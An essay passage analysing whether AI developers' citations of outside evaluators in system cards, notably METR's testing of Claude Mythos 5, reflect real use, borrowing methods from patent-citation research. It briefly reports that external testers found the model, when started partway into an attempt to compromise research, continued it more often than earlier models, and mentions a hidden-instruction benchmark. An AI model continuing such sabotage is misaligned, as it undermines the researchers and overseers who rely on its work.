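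An earlier draft, *How do I know what you know?* (2004), covers 442,839 patents with 5.4 million citations and gives a second figure, that examiners added only 40% of all citations. Both figures are right, because the first is an average over patents and the second pools all the citations. Suppose one patent has two citations, both from the examiner, and another has 18 from the inventor and two from the examiner. Examiners added 55% of the citations on the average patent, but only 18% of the citations overall (four of 22). References in system cards can also be averaged over cards or pooled, and one very long card could dominate the pooled figure.

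Alcácer and Gittelman expected examiners to add patents that inventors were unlikely to know about, such as those from distant places, but examiners cited patents at nearly the same distances as inventors did. The extra citations therefore can't be assumed to cancel out as noise, and they can make a pattern look more certain than it is. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) found that differences between firms explained most of the variation in examiners' share of citations, and that a substantial number of firms won patents without listing any citations of their own.

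*Lens or Prism?* by Roach and Cohen (2013) is the study most directly relevant to academic and nonprofit research. Roach and Cohen matched patents to a survey of company research laboratories and compared the patents' citations with the laboratories' reported use of public research. The citations captured written knowledge but seemed to miss knowledge that moved through private contacts and contracts. Roach and Cohen warn that patent citations could therefore substantially understate how much public research helps companies innovate. Citations to journals and conferences were a better guide than citations to other patents.

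Many patent citations therefore don't reflect any use, and a good deal of use doesn't leave a citation. Torrisi and colleagues also compared citations with inventors' own assessments, but of other businesses as sources of knowledge. They attribute part of the mismatch to strategic reasons for citing.

### Where the comparison with patents fails

US inventors must disclose any relevant earlier work they know about, and hiding it can invalidate the patent. Alcácer and Gittelman quote a patent attorney who remembers company lawyers warning engineers about fraud charges and imprisonment. AI developers have no comparable duty to name the source of every method in a system card, so uncited use is probably more common in system cards than in patents.

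An inventor may have mixed feelings about citing an earlier patent, because it can limit what the inventor is allowed to claim. But a developer that names an outside tester usually gives up nothing and looks more responsible.

System cards don't have government examiners adding references either, so nearly every reference in the Mythos Preview card is there because someone at Anthropic wanted it. We therefore can't assume that the estimate that half of patent citations reflect no flow of knowledge applies to system cards. Cards should have fewer references to work the developer had never heard of, but they may well have more references meant mainly to persuade.

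The finding about private contacts and contracts probably does carry over, since joint research and commissioned tests both depend on them.

Where a reference appears may be as informative as how many references there are. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) collects the scientific references in the main text of patents as a new measure of what inventors draw on. Likewise, in a system card, a reference in the description of how staff ran a test is better evidence of use than one in a summary.

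### Correcting a raw count

If one knew how often developers cite the work they use and the work they don't use, one could correct a count of references for both kinds of error. Start with a list of outside works that a developer could plausibly have used. Let a be the share it adopted, s the share of adopted works that it cites, and f the share of non-adopted works that it cites anyway. The share of all the works that it cites, C, is then

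C = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Solving for the adopted share gives

a = (C − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes.

The inputs in the following table are invented. In both scenarios, the developer cites 30 of 100 outside works. The numbers of works are rounded.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted works that the developer cites (s) | 50% | 60% |
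| Non-adopted works that the developer cites (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Works adopted | 33 | 45 |
| Adopted and cited | 17 | 27 |
| Adopted but not cited | 17 | 18 |
| Cited but not adopted | 13 | 3 |

The same raw count could come from a developer that adopted a third of the works or from one that adopted almost half. A reference is also weaker evidence of adoption in scenario A, where only about 56% of references reflect adoption, than in scenario B, where 91% do. The likelihood ratio of a reference (s/f), as used in the earlier example, is 2.5 in scenario A and 12 in scenario B.

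The correction becomes unreliable when s and f are close together. If s is 35% and f is 25%, a cited share of 30% implies that the developer adopted half of the works. If the developer cites two more works, the estimate rises to 70%. When s and f are equal, references contain no information about adoption, and the formula divides by zero.

Nobody has measured s or f for system cards, and both surely depend on what kind of work the developer used. For benchmarks, s should be high because a score means little without the benchmark's name, but it is probably low for training methods such as inoculation prompting. It would therefore be better to correct the figures for benchmarks and training methods separately.

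A survey like that of Jaffe and colleagues would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could ask a developer's staff about papers that a card cites and about similar papers that it doesn't, without telling them which are which. This would give the share of each group that the staff had used, and the two shares could then be weighted by the size of the groups:

a = C × (share of cited works used) + (1 − C) × (share of uncited works used)

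With invented shares of 50% and 10%, and C still at 30%, the developer would have used 15% + 7%, or 22%, of the works. The staff would have to be willing and allowed to answer, though, and system cards don't usually say how to contact the people who wrote them.

### Who gains from a reference?

Developers have several reasons to name outsiders besides crediting them for ideas. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index partly on whether outsiders test their models before release. Business customers and journalists may also look for such testing.

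Developers now also face legal pressure to report external evaluations. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much third-party evaluators were involved. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, generally calls for independent external evaluations of the models with the most serious risks. A developer can satisfy both without explaining what it changed because of a test.

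Anthropic itself links external testing to legal compliance in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. It says it engages external evaluators "as part of" its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as SB 53. It adds that their input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Testing can serve both purposes, but the presence of an outside test doesn't show that the developer wanted to learn from it.

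The law also makes careless references riskier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed an outside group's support could face legal trouble, though an accurate but unimportant statement would be safe.

Outside groups also benefit from being cited. A nonprofit has to convince its funders that its work makes a difference. It can easily show them a mention in a leading company's system card, but it is much harder to show that the company would have acted differently without the nonprofit. METR's claim to have introduced the idea of safety frameworks, for instance, is about its impact as well as history. Credit also seems to matter for smaller contributions. In a changelog entry of 11 June, Anthropic noted that it had added the contribution of CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, to its description of a virology test. Somebody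 thought the omission was worth correcting, though the entry doesn't show who asked for the change.

The developer and the nonprofit therefore both benefit from a prominent reference, and neither has much reason to announce that the work changed nothing. Even if both are honest, their agreement about the nonprofit's influence is weaker evidence than it first appears, because their interests aren't opposed.

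### Four tests of use

Some features of a reference are hard to explain if the developer only wanted credibility. Readers could check for these four:

- **The result could have changed a decision.** The test finished before the decision, and the developer says what it would have done after a different result, or at least lists the test among its reasons.
- **Unfavourable findings appear.** The developer reports outside results that make the model or its own testing look worse, and doesn't confine them to a late chapter.
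- **The tester controlled its own text.** The outside group wrote the account of its work, or published its own version without needing approval.
- **The practice recurs.** The developer uses the same method or tester for later models, including when the results are inconvenient.

Passing one of these isn't enough. A company can print an unfavourable finding and then ignore it, as Anthropic may have done with Andon Labs' results, and a yearly test can become a routine whose results nobody reads. The first of the four is the most important because it is closest to the definition of adoption, but it is the hardest to check from outside. The other three are mainly useful as signs that the developer treated the work as evidence rather than publicity.

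Failing a test doesn't prove that a reference only lends credibility. The developer might have taken the result very seriously and found that it confirmed the existing plan.

### METR in the Fable 5 card

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic assesses whether the model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The executive summary concludes that the model remains well below the level of the company's human engineers and that its abilities are on the expected trend. Anthropic then writes that external testing by METR was "consistent with this conclusion".

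The section on METR's test has much more detail. METR ran a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR tested had solved. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about what to measure.

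METR didn't set the upper limit it sought, and in the passage Anthropic reproduces, it writes that doing so by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. It found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and judged that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that a more confident one would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

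**Could the result have changed the decision?** Anthropic writes that it incorporated METR's results into its overall risk assessment. But it says its conclusion on this threshold "rests on two findings", and neither comes from METR. The more important is that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to being able to replace them. The other is that neither the company's capability index nor its internal measures showed a sustained, dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

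METR also assessed something slightly different from Anthropic's threshold, which covers AI that dramatically accelerates research as well as AI that fully automates it. Anthropic was looking for a doubling in the pace of its progress. A model that couldn't run a project of several weeks by itself could still double the speed of the people who use it. The word "consistent" is therefore accurate, but METR could have reached the same judgement about a model that had crossed the threshold.

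METR's agreement wasn't fully independent either. METR writes that Anthropic gave it a small amount of additional evidence suggesting that its reading of the results was correct. So some of the outside support Anthropic cites came from Anthropic itself. Counting that part as separate evidence would repeat the mistake in the earlier example with the shared software package.

By this test, the reference is weak evidence of use. A bad enough result might still have changed Anthropic's mind, and an alarming report from METR just before a launch would probably have been hard to ignore. But the card doesn't state what kind of result would have mattered.

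Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's own automated research tasks, so Anthropic no longer relied on those tasks to show that the model was below the danger level. An upper limit from METR would therefore have been especially valuable, but METR's test had the same problem and did not provide one.

Unfavourable findings do appear in the body of the card. Anthropic includes METR's failure to find an upper limit, the model's new successes and METR's request for more time and information. None of this is in the executive summary, which names only two outside testing organisations, METR and Gray Swan, on whose benchmark for hidden instructions the model got the best result yet. A later section on alignment risk includes another unfavourable finding: when external testers started the model partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued more often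 than earlier models. Anthropic didn't consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the first steps themselves, and it left its overall risk assessment unchanged. Someone who read only the summary would get a more favourable picture of the outside testing than someone who read the whole card.

METR largely controlled its text. Anthropic quotes several paragraphs of METR's report, with the model's name in square brackets where it replaced the original wording. This clearly improves on the Mythos Preview card two months earlier, where Anthropic took METR's findings into account but didn't report them. Anthropic still chose which parts to quote and wrote the one-line summary that most readers will see.

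The practice recurs. METR tested Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, reports that METR also carried out several preliminary assessments of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic named METR again for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. This looks like a settled arrangement, though a company might keep one up for legal as well as scientific reasons.

METR's work was a real test with candid results, so the reference is more than decoration. But in the executive summary, Anthropic uses it to support a conclusion it had reached on other grounds, which is the kind of citation Gilbert described.

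A much less conspicuous reference in the same chapter seems to have mattered more. Anthropic's capability index is its own version of Epoch AI's, and the card links to the paper by Ho and colleagues. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and both were about equally far above the older trend line. Anthropic argues that if AI were already speeding up its research in a compounding way, Mythos 5 should have moved further from that line. This argument was part of one of the two findings behind the decision, although the summary names METR and not Epoch.

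### Can a reference made for show bind a developer later?

A company's motives for a reference may not matter much in the long run. Once a developer has told the public that outsiders test its models, people notice if the testing stops. Its staff can cite the published statement in internal arguments, and regulators can ask whether it is true.

In its passage in the Fable 5 card, METR asked for more time, more evaluations and more information. Readers can check later cards to see whether METR received them. If it didn't, Anthropic can hardly claim that it was unaware of the problem, because it published the request.

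Citing a group's work as support also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss that group when they disagree. thezvi used METR's November estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research to dispute the company's decision on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could still have argued that the estimate was wrong or covered a different model. But it had cited METR's testing in support of its own conclusions, so it couldn't easily argue that METR's opinion was irrelevant.

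The November case also shows the limits of the reply, because Anthropic kept its decision. Public references make it harder for a company to ignore outsiders, but it can still do it. In February, Anthropic had already given up its general commitment to pause, despite years of public statements about it. A company can also make a reference less binding without breaking a promise, for instance by replacing testers' names with a phrase such as "external partners".

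How much a reference binds a developer therefore depends largely on its wording. "METR's testing was consistent with our conclusion" doesn't commit Anthropic to anything about the next model. If Anthropic had written that it wouldn't release a model until METR had set an upper limit on the model's research abilities, it would have had to delay the June launch.
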